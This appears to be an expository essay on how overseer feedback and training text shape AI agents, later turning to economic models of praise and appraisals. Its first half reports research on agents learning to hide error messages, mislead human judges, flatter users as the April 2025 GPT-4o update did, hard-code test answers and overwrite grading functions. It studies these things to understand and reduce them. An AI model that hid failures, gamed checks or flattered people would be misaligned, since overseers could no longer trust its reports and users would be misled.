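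In deceptive inflation, the agent raises both the average overestimate and the average $G_{\text{obs}}$ above their levels under the best policy. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts fail. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average if errors are left visible and 0 if they are hidden. When the log contains no message, the overseer believes with probability $h$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried, which is worth 0. The overseer therefore values attempts with errors hidden at $3 - 3h$ on average. This exceeds 0.5 when $h$ is below 5/6, so even a moderately suspicious overseer trains the agent to hide errors.

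In overjustification, the agent reduces the overseer's average underestimate of its work but does worse in reality. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 and normally leaves no message. A long log would prove that it happened, but lowers that value by 1 because someone has to read it. If the overseer thinks a missing message is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, which is worth 0, the quiet installation looks worth 2 and the logged one looks worth 3. The agent therefore learns to produce the long log, although the quiet installation is better.

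Suppose training on the overseer's preferences produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy would have looked worse to the overseer. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that what happened fully determines the log. The result also applies to DPO.

One possible remedy is to model what the overseer believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding the ball. A program that modeled this mistake could credit the praise to grasping, which is what the people thought they saw, and then reward real grasps.

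Lang and colleagues tested this idea on their installation examples with a simulated overseer whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Ordinary training chose the wrong action in all four settings. Training with the belief model chose the best action in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even when the program knows the overseer's beliefs exactly, more than one set of values can fit the overseer's preferences. Suppose a log that reports success is equally likely to come from an attempt with hidden errors or one without. The program can then learn only the average value of the two from the overseer's preferences, say 6. Values of 6 and 6 fit, but so do 12 for hiding errors and 0 for not hiding them, and a program that chose the second pair would train the agent to hide errors.

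Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about everything an agent might have done, so Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each with a strength. They also show that a model of the overseer need not be exact if it is flexible enough to represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows. They propose building such models from large AI models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

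### An experiment on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show this kind of inflation with real people. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but not more correct. The judges' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness in a further test, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, this reward did not cover the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure".

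Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the code. The reward model for the story questions was not given the story, so it had no way to identify the right answers and could reward only plausible arguments. The code also cut short the stories given to the model in training, leaving about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. In their rerun, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

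Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text for both the agent and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they used the new model but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose. They tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation.

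The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. They are better evidence about an extreme case of partial observation, where the reward model lacks the information needed to settle the question and the agent usually lacks it too. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in a commercial product, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

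### Praise for improvement

Marks from an overseer who sees everything can still mislead a training program if it is built on a wrong assumption about what they measure. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainers gave a mark on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (strong reward). The researchers had programmed the dogs' moves in advance. In the first two rounds, each dog walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

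Trainers judged the same first step of that third round against what they had come to expect from the dog. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. Individual ratings varied widely, but the difference between the dogs that had crossed the green squares and each of the other two groups was statistically significant.

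Marks for improvement resemble an advantage more than a reward. Suppose a lookup table is worth 0, a date converter with a small bug 0.6 and a correct converter 1. A trainer who marks improvement gives the buggy converter +0.6 if the agent has been writing only lookup tables, and −0.4 if it has been writing only correct converters. In the second case, another correct converter gets 0 because nothing has improved.

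All these marks push the agent in the right direction if they are used immediately in the policy gradient. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, an algorithm that uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage, and taught a physical robot five behaviours with it. But if a developer stores the marks and later treats them as measures of quality, the buggy converter, which earned +0.6 early on, will rank above the correct converter, which earned 0 later. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier program, which treated feedback as independent of the agent's current behaviour, unlearned what it had been doing well. A developer who records which version of the agent earned each mark can at least separate the early marks from the late ones.

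### Lenient marks and the GPT-4o update

Leniency can also be harmless to training. If an overseer adds two points to every mark, the average rises by two and every advantage stays the same. But on a scale that stops at 10, work that deserves an 8, 9 or 10 gets a 10, so work better than an 8 earns no extra reward. Leniency is likely to do more harm when it depends on something the agent can easily produce, such as agreement with the overseer. A worker can discount praise from a manager they know is lenient, but the policy gradient does not correct for this kind of leniency.

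OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

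The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 60% and user ratings have 40%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.60. If those weights are swapped, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64, with the same individual scores.

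Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI published no comparison of the same update with and without the users' ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

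A user who clicks thumbs-up on bad advice may have been sincerely persuaded by it, or may have seen that it was poor and flattered the agent out of politeness. Either way, the same words get the same reward, so the effect on the parameters is the same. This is also true when an overseer passes a lookup table with an invented log, whether the overseer believed the log or wanted to be kind.

An overseer's reason for giving undeserved marks affects which answers get them, and that pattern determines what the agent learns. An overseer who believes invented logs passes only the wrong answers that include them, so the agent learns to invent logs. An overseer who flatters everyone passes everything, and the agent learns nothing from the marks. If the overseer is kind only when the agent apologises, training makes apologies more common. The remedy also depends on the reason. A tool that reruns the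 tests would help an overseer who believes the logs, but not one who is being kind, because that overseer already knows that the code fails.

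## True descriptions of a fault that may strengthen it

An overseer who finds the lookup table can judge the act ("this function is wrong because it only stores six answers") or describe the agent ("this agent cheats on tests"). Both statements can be true, but the description also covers tasks the agent has not tried yet, whereas the judgement is only about one file.

Judgements and descriptions also tend to enter training by different routes. A judgement can become a reward, while a description usually enters as text, and training on a text makes all its words more likely. A model trained on "this agent cheats on tests, and that is wrong" learns to predict both that the agent cheats and that people disapprove.

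A language model that has only learned to continue text acts as an assistant by predicting what an assistant would write, so predicting a fault can lead the model to commit it. Suppose the model treats "the assistant" as either a cheat, who uses lookup tables half the time, or an honest programmer, who never does. If it gives the cheat a probability of 10%, it writes a lookup table in 5% of tasks. If training on incident reports raises that probability to 30%, it writes one in 15% of tasks, even if no report contained a lookup table. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the information that changes the answer comes from training, not the prompt.

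In this simple picture, a true description need not make the fault worse. If the agent uses lookup tables in 5% of tasks and learns exactly that from the reports, the share stays at 5%. But people write incident reports only about the tasks where the fault occurs. From a thousand accurate reports on the 5%, and none on the other 95%, the agent can learn that lookup tables are normal.

Text about failures does not always strengthen them. Song and colleagues' models gave better first answers after learning to predict criticism, but the criticism was about particular answers and did not describe the kind of model that wrote them.

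### Documents that say a model cheats

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested descriptions of the agent directly in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they describe as preliminary work at Anthropic. They had a model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one describing it as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that it never hacks. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The researchers then trained several models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with an incentive to cut corners.

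In the model labelled XL, the share of responses with reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said the opposite. In a Haiku model, the share rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. The model labelled L did not hack more after training on the first set, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. Some of the "hacks" were harmless because the criteria for reward hacking were loose and included, for example, whether a text used pretentious language.

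In a coding test with a clearer criterion, the model could overwrite the function that graded it. After brief training on answer format, the Haiku model given documents saying that Claude cheats tried to do this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model given none. Further, more realistic training removed this increase and almost all of the increase in deception. Reward hacking stayed slightly higher, though Hu and colleagues say some of those differences may be due to chance.

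The documents may still have left a hidden effect. In another experiment, further training made reasoning about reward very rare in all the models. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, every model hacked more, but the models trained on documents saying that Claude cheats reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

Both sets of documents were fictional. The favourable set described the models as never hacking, which was false, but it made hacking rarer. A flattering description can therefore become somewhat more accurate through its effect on the models, although they still hacked 3.5% of the time.

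### Changing what a model reads about AI

Hu and colleagues added their documents to models that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what they read about AI systems in general. Each model saw 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage with better text. One model had ordinary text. For another, a filter removed most text about AI, along with text about menacing fictional machines. Two more had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and took either the misaligned or the aligned action. (An aligned action here is one that serves the developers' intentions, such as accepting a shutdown.)

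The evaluation had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and wrote synthetic documents about their scenarios. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. They asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders. They also tested models that received the documents only in the final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic.

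The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives results on the article questions after post-training, with a prompt telling the model that it is an AI assistant. Post-training consisted of imitating about two million example conversations, followed by DPO.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
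| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which extended to questions without matching documents. The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence that bad examples corrupt a model. Choosing at random between two options gives 50%, so both models were close to guessing, and they hardly differed on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so small differences may also be luck.

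Adding the documents about misaligned AI at the end produced a clear preference for the misaligned option, using about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. Part of this effect survived post-training. After post-training, the model trained on such documents throughout preferred the misaligned option less than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

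These were small models choosing between two written options, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test closer to how companies build agents. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could mask the documents' effect.

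On Tice's own questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. The two versions trained on aligned or misaligned documents mostly scored alike on seven evaluations of conversation, but the aligned version behaved better in a blackmail scenario and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark about concern for people's well-being. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acted as an agent, including coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

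Both versions of the model trained with the documents did at least as well as the version trained without them on every conversation evaluation. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well, but did not test this. It also warns that 340 million tokens may be too few, that inserting the documents earlier might work better, and that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. The experiment therefore found no broad effect from one set of documents in one model, but it does not rule out such an effect from other documents.

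### Relabelling a fault as requested

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from a bad example by changing the request before it. Answering "convert this date" with a lookup table suggests an assistant that cheats, but the same table suggests one that follows instructions if the request was "write code that works only on the given test".

Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on three faults besides hard-coded answers: praising users' wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and rating restaurant reviews higher because they mentioned ambiance. It reduced all three, but small changes of wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The method also made two of the six models more likely to obey later requests for the bad behaviour.

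In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the technique against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads it to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. The wider misbehaviour fell sharply on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

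They argue that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Training it to imitate an answer with probability $p$ then pushes that answer's score up in proportion to $1-p$. If the lookup table has a probability of 0.02 under the ordinary prompt and 0.9 under the instruction, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.1.

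This cannot be the whole explanation. One of Wichers and colleagues' models never hard-coded before training, even when instructed to, so the instruction cannot have made the bad answers much less surprising, yet it still worked. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose that any fixed text present in training but absent in testing would produce part of the effect, because the model ties what it learns to that text. Across seven replicated setups, irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed the fault too. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour along with the fault. Varying their wording restored the wanted behaviour, but usually brought back some of the fault as well.

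The meaning of the prompt still seems to matter. Both original papers found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts which elicit the fault worked better than placebo prompts, and that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

If a model learns to associate a fault with the training prompt, similar prompts may bring the fault back. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when a similar teaching purpose was added to the questions. In another experiment, some models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" took on a harmful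 persona again when told never to adopt unexpected characters. An instruction not to hard-code answers might likewise trigger hard-coding in an inoculated agent.

Suppressing a fault also does not teach the right behaviour. When a user makes a false claim, a good reply must correct it, not just avoid agreeing. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

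### Whether the relabelled example is a distorted report

In their experiments, Wichers and Tan added the instruction to existing answers. Such an example is false as a record of what happened, because nobody had asked for a lookup table. It misstates why the agent wrote the table, but it does not call the table good work.

A developer can avoid the false record by giving the instruction before the agent answers, so that the agent really has received the request or permission. Jose and Stastny did this when they told their models during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. In one prompt, Wichers and colleagues tell the model that its code is being judged on whether it passes the test shown, even if it is not a general solution. If that test were the reward in reinforcement learning, this prompt would describe the grading more accurately than an ordinary request for a working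 function.

Giving the instruction beforehand may also have fewer side effects. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When it later received unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

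The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is harder to defend as accurate. Tan and colleagues also used it when training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it still reduced the wider misbehaviour. A member of the Wichers project argued in a comment on the project's announcement that inoculation works by requesting worse behaviour than the training data contain, rather than by matching the instruction to what training reinforces. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from exaggeration, and a developer with a policy of honesty towards its models would have to decide whether to allow that exaggeration.

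### The case for keeping descriptions out

The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* drew on Hu and colleagues' experiment to warn that published descriptions of threats from AI may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. This argument supports withholding a true report of a fault only if the report would reach the training data, training on it would strengthen the fault, the effect would survive later training, and leaving the report out would do less harm than including it.

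Public reports may well end up in training data, but a single 2,000-token report would be only about 1/75,000 of the text that Hu and colleagues used to teach their models that Claude cheats. Many reports of the same fault could add up, but none of these experiments shows how many it would take to have an effect.

The evidence that descriptions strengthen a fault comes from training on fictional documents, and it is strongest for behaviour close to what those documents describe. None of these experiments trained a model on true incident reports that also included how often the fault occurred and what the agent should have done. Such reports might have a weaker effect, or none.

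Whether the effect lasts seems to depend on timing. Realistic further training removed most of it in Hu and colleagues' models, and OpenAI found no consistent sign of it in agentic tasks. But documents added at the end of pretraining still led Tice and colleagues' models to make more misaligned choices after post-training. A developer therefore has most reason to be cautious when training on descriptions of a fault comes late and is followed by little training in the correct behaviour.

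Adding descriptions of correct behaviour may work better than leaving out descriptions of the fault. In Tice and colleagues' models, adding documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did. Doing both reduced these choices to 4% on the article questions, but after post-training the filter made almost no difference (11% against 12%). Many of the helpful documents described an AI system that considered the misaligned action and then rejected it, so they mentioned the fault and showed what to do instead. General stories about kind AI systems helped much less, perhaps because most of their words were about plot and scenery.

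For the date function, a report could pair the fault with the right response: "Earlier versions stored the test answers. The right response is to write a parser and say which dates the tests miss." This is true even if the current agent still cheats, whereas "the agent now writes parsers" might be false.

The correct behaviour probably has to concern the same situation as the fault. *Conditional misalignment* mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a coding format. The training data contained examples of a fault, which may have a stronger effect than descriptions, but the helpful conversations did not correct what the model had learned about code.

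An agent that has never read about a fault may also be worse at avoiding it. Tice and colleagues suggest that their filtered model did worse than the models given aligned documents because it knew little about high-stakes choices and the reasons against harmful actions. An agent that doesn't know it tends to write lookup tables also can't warn a user about them or know to check its own work for them.

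A developer can publish a report of a fault, so that users and other developers learn of it, but exclude the report from its own training data. Other companies may still train on it. Tice and colleagues think filtering training data remains useful for removing some details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. Filtering is also useful for removing test cases that the developer has reserved for measurement.

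## When an agent can believe an unverifiable evaluation

The argument that silence means the worst news depends on the agent being able to check any score it sees. A worker usually can't check a remark such as "you have a talent for this", because the manager's judgement is the only evidence for it. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the recipient can't check it. In their models, the agent is a human worker who reads the message, decides how much to believe it and then chooses how hard to work.

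### Why universal praise tells a worker nothing

*The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees* (Kamphorst and Swank, 2012) assumes that a worker's output is his ability multiplied by his effort. Suppose that ability is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and that the worker doesn't know which. His pay equals his output, and an effort of $e$ costs him $e^2/2$. He then does best by setting his effort equal to his estimate of his ability. If he believes his manager's appraisals, he chooses an effort of 2 after praise and 1 after criticism.

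The manager wants as much output as possible. A weak worker produces 1 × 2 = 2 after praise but only 1 × 1 = 1 after criticism, so she praises weak workers as well as able ones. Workers who understand this learn nothing from praise and go back to the average estimate, 1.5, which makes average output 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If she gave honest appraisals and workers believed them, average output would be 2.5, the average of 4 from able workers and 1 from weak ones. The manager would therefore gain if she could commit to honesty, but without that commitment she gets more output from each weak worker by praising him falsely.

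The example depends on ability and effort being complements, meaning that an hour of effort produces more when the worker is able. If workers who felt able relaxed instead, the manager would want everyone to feel slightly inadequate, and workers would have the same reason to disbelieve criticism.

### Three grades from a slightly biased overseer

The manager in this example would raise a worker's estimate as far as she could. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker wants to exaggerate only up to a point. For instance, an overseer might want a worker to be a little overconfident, but not so overconfident that he takes on jobs he cannot finish.

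Suppose a worker's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer knows his ability and wants him to overestimate it by 0.05. Her loss is the square of the difference between his estimate and the one she wants. The worker wants an accurate estimate and knows about her bias. The model has no payments, and it includes effort only as whatever the worker does based on his estimate.

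The overseer cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the worker believed her, she would report 0.55 for an ability of 0.50. If he subtracted 0.05 from every report to allow for this, she would report 0.60. If she instead reports one of a few broad grades, she can exaggerate only by a whole grade, which may raise his estimate further than she wants.

At the boundary between two grades, the overseer must be indifferent between them, or she would move workers near the boundary from one to the other. The worker's estimate after each grade is the average ability within it. If $c_i$ is the boundary between a grade that starts at $c_{i-1}$ and one that ends at $c_{i+1}$, and $b$ is the bias, her preferred estimate $c_i + b$ must lie halfway between the two averages:

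$$c_i + b = \frac12\left(\frac{c_{i-1}+c_i}{2} + \frac{c_i+c_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$c_{i+1} - c_i = (c_i - c_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each grade must therefore be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. With three grades, the widths are $w$, $w + 0.2$ and $w + 0.4$. They must add up to 1, so $w$ is 0.133. A fourth grade would not fit, because even if the lowest grade had zero width, the widths would add up to 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

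| Grade | Abilities it covers | Worker's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If a worker's ability is 0.40, the overseer would like him to believe it is 0.45. The middle grade would leave his belief 0.15 below that and the high grade would put it 0.28 above, so she gives him the middle grade.

If the three grades covered equal thirds of the ability range, the overseer would inflate some of them. The bottom grade would give an estimate of 0.167 and the middle grade 0.50. For a worker with an ability of 0.30, she wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.50, so she would give him the middle grade. Making the middle grade wider than the bottom one prevents this, because its average is then too far above the estimate she wants for a worker who just misses it. For the same reason, low grades are more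 precise than high ones. The low grade tells a worker his ability to within 0.133, while the high grade tells him only that he is in the top 53% of workers.

The maximum number of grades falls as the bias grows. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven, and at 0.25 or more the worker can learn nothing from the grade. The overseer can also use fewer grades than the bias allows. With a bias of 0.05, for example, she could use two grades that meet at 0.4. The worker could also ignore whatever she says, in which case she has no reason to choose her words carefully. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible with cheap talk.

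More than half the workers get the top grade. This doesn't make them overconfident on average, because each worker takes into account how easy the grade was to get. Real ratings also cluster at the top. Kamphorst and Swank cite a 1980 study of 7,000 performance ratings, 95% of which were "good" or "outstanding".

To allow correctly for his overseer's bias, the worker must know how biased the overseer is, which is a lot to assume. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors in a Scandinavian service company differed widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality. A worker with a new supervisor may not know whether the supervisor rates the top half of workers "good" or nearly all of them.

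### A manager who wants to look competent

Workers usually have some idea of how well they are doing, and a manager who contradicts it may lose their trust. Kamphorst and Swank model this with competent managers, who can judge ability and output, and incompetent ones, who can judge neither. A competent manager pays the worker what his output is worth. An incompetent one pays a fixed amount because she can't tell how much he has produced. The worker therefore has a reason to work only if he thinks his manager is competent, and he uses the appraisal to judge her as well as himself.

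In the simplest version, the worker already knows his ability. Suppose again that it is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that half of all managers are competent. Competent managers tell the truth, since a wrong appraisal would expose them as incompetent. Incompetent managers have to guess, and with these numbers they always guess "able". An able worker who hears this thinks there is a 50% chance that his manager is competent, chooses an effort of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and produces 2. A weak worker who hears it knows that his manager is guessing and makes no effort.

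Guessing "able" therefore yields an average output of 1. If an incompetent manager said "weak", a weak worker would take her for a competent one, since only competent managers say it, and would put in an effort of 1 and produce 1. An able worker would do nothing, so the average would be only 0.5. Incompetent managers therefore do better by always praising, and 75% of workers receive praise although only half are able. Weak workers work hard when they receive accurate criticism, because it shows that the manager will notice what they produce, and don't work at all when they are flattered.

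In the fuller version, the worker has only a rough idea of his ability, so even a competent manager is tempted to overpraise him. The risk to her reputation restrains her when he probably already suspects that he is weak. Kamphorst and Swank note that this restraint disappears if every manager is competent, because there is no reputation to protect, or if workers have no idea of their own ability, because no appraisal can contradict them. In both cases managers always praise, so their praise is uninformative. The model also assumes that the manager, like most middle managers, does not pay wages out of her own pocket. An owner who does pay them would have a reason to call good work poor.

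### Bonuses that make praise expensive

An overseer can make her praise more believable by attaching a voluntary bonus to it. In the first example, with abilities of 1 and 2, a worker who believes the praise raises his effort from 1 to 2, which adds 1 to the output of a weak worker and 2 to the output of an able one. If the bonus is 1.5, the overseer gains from paying it only when the worker is able, so a worker who receives it can believe the praise. This works only because confidence adds more to an able worker's output. If it added the same to everyone's, any bonus worth paying to one worker would be worth paying to all.

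*Discretionary Bonuses as a Feedback Mechanism* analyses such payments in a relationship with a limited number of periods. The overseer forms a private opinion of the worker's performance and may pay a bonus that no contract requires. Her bonuses are credible feedback, but they do not fully separate good from bad performance, which fits the compressed ratings often seen in firms. Small bonuses can also have a large effect on effort if the overseer's own stake in the project is small. The example suggests why. If she values output at only a tenth as much, she gains 0.1 from flattering a weak worker and 0.2 from praising an able one, so a bonus of 0.15 is worth paying only for the able one. The worker's effort depends on his own pay, so it rises by as much as before.

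Credible feedback can be valuable even if it doesn't affect effort. In *Subjective Evaluations* (2015), nobody knows at the start how well the worker and the firm suit each other, and the firm's opinion is private. Bonuses make the firm's feedback credible, so well-matched workers are less inclined to accept offers from elsewhere.

### Balancing praise against the wage bill

An employer who pays according to her own evaluations is tempted to understate a worker's performance to save wages now, and to overstate it to make the worker more confident and so more productive later. Zábojník (2010), in *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback*, shows that a firm can set salaries so that these temptations cancel out. To keep employers honest, earlier theories had to rely on either a reputation built up over an endless relationship or the threat that cheated workers would quit or sabotage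 the firm.

The model covers two periods. At the start, neither the firm nor the worker knows the worker's ability. He divides his effort among several tasks, and his ability multiplies the effect of that effort on his chance of success. The cost of each task to him rises with the square of the effort he spends on it. At the end of the first period, the firm privately observes his expected contribution, works out his ability from it and gives him an evaluation. His pay can depend on the evaluation and on an objective measure that anyone can check, but that measure does not weight the tasks as the firm would. Neither side minds risk.

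Suppose a salesperson divides his effort between selling and after-sales service, which are equally valuable to the firm, but the objective measure counts only sales. In the second year he receives a bonus, equal to a fraction $\beta$ of the value of a success, if the measure comes out well. If he believes that his ability is $m$, his selling effort is proportional to $\beta m$. With a true ability of $a$, the firm's gain from his work, after paying the expected bonus, is proportional to

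$$\beta(1-\beta)\,a\,m$$

The gain grows with $m$, so the firm would like the worker to overestimate himself. It also grows with $a$, so extra confidence is worth more to the firm in an able worker. To stop the firm from inflating evaluations, each one must come with a salary of $\tfrac12\beta(1-\beta)m^2$ in the same units. Suppose a success is worth 400 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The gain is then $100am$ and the salary is $50m^2$. For a worker whose ability is 0.6, the firm's options include these:

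| Evaluation | Gain from next year's work | Salary | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.6 (true) | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |

The truthful evaluation is the most profitable one for the firm. For this to hold, the salary has to rise faster and faster with the evaluation, because the firm has more to gain from flattering a worker who is already able.

The same salary rule motivates the worker in the first year. The firm judges his ability by comparing what he contributed with the effort it expected from him. If he works less than expected, he looks less able and earns less.

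Honest evaluations can motivate the worker only if the firm also uses the objective measure, even though it is flawed. If $\beta$ is 0, the worker has no reason to work in the second year, so the firm gains nothing from his confidence. Evaluations can then be honest only if his pay does not depend on them, so they cannot motivate him. The same is true of a measure that rewards only useless effort. If $\beta$ is 1, the expected bonus equals everything the extra effort earns, so the firm again gains nothing from a confident worker. A firm that wants evaluations to motivate must therefore pay a smaller second-year bonus than would otherwise be best, and accept less effort in that year.

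The salary rule need not be in the contract. Zábojník finds an equilibrium in which the firm chooses the payment itself and the worker correctly infers the firm's opinion from the amount. In another equilibrium, the firm always pays the minimum and workers learn nothing from their pay. So without a contract, the rule works only if workers expect the firm to follow it.

### A fixed number of good grades

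Some companies decide in advance how many workers will get each grade, which is called forced distribution. Zábojník's example is General Electric's "vitality curve". The total wage bill is the same whoever gets the good grades, so the firm cannot save money by marking a worker down. It also cannot inflate one worker's grade without lowering another's.

The firm still has to decide who gets which grade. Suppose it has two workers with abilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and workers' abilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. On average, the better of two workers has an ability of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so workers who believe their grades estimate their own abilities at these values. The firm's gain is proportional to 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7 if it ranks them correctly, and to 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5 if it swaps them. The firm does better by telling the truth, although here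 too workers might ignore the grades.

With very many workers, a forced distribution can match the true spread of abilities, so each worker learns exactly where he ranks. The firm can then set the second-year bonus at its best level and base first-year pay on evaluations alone, which avoids the distortion in the objective measure. Zábojník proves that the firm does better this way than under any contract without a forced distribution.

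With few workers, a rank is a poor guide to ability. If the two workers have abilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the lower-ranked one still concludes that his ability is about 1/3, and works too little. When abilities are evenly spread and each of $n$ workers gets his own rank, the ranks provide $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the second-year benefit of exact evaluations. That is a third of the benefit with two workers, 82% with ten and 98% with a hundred.

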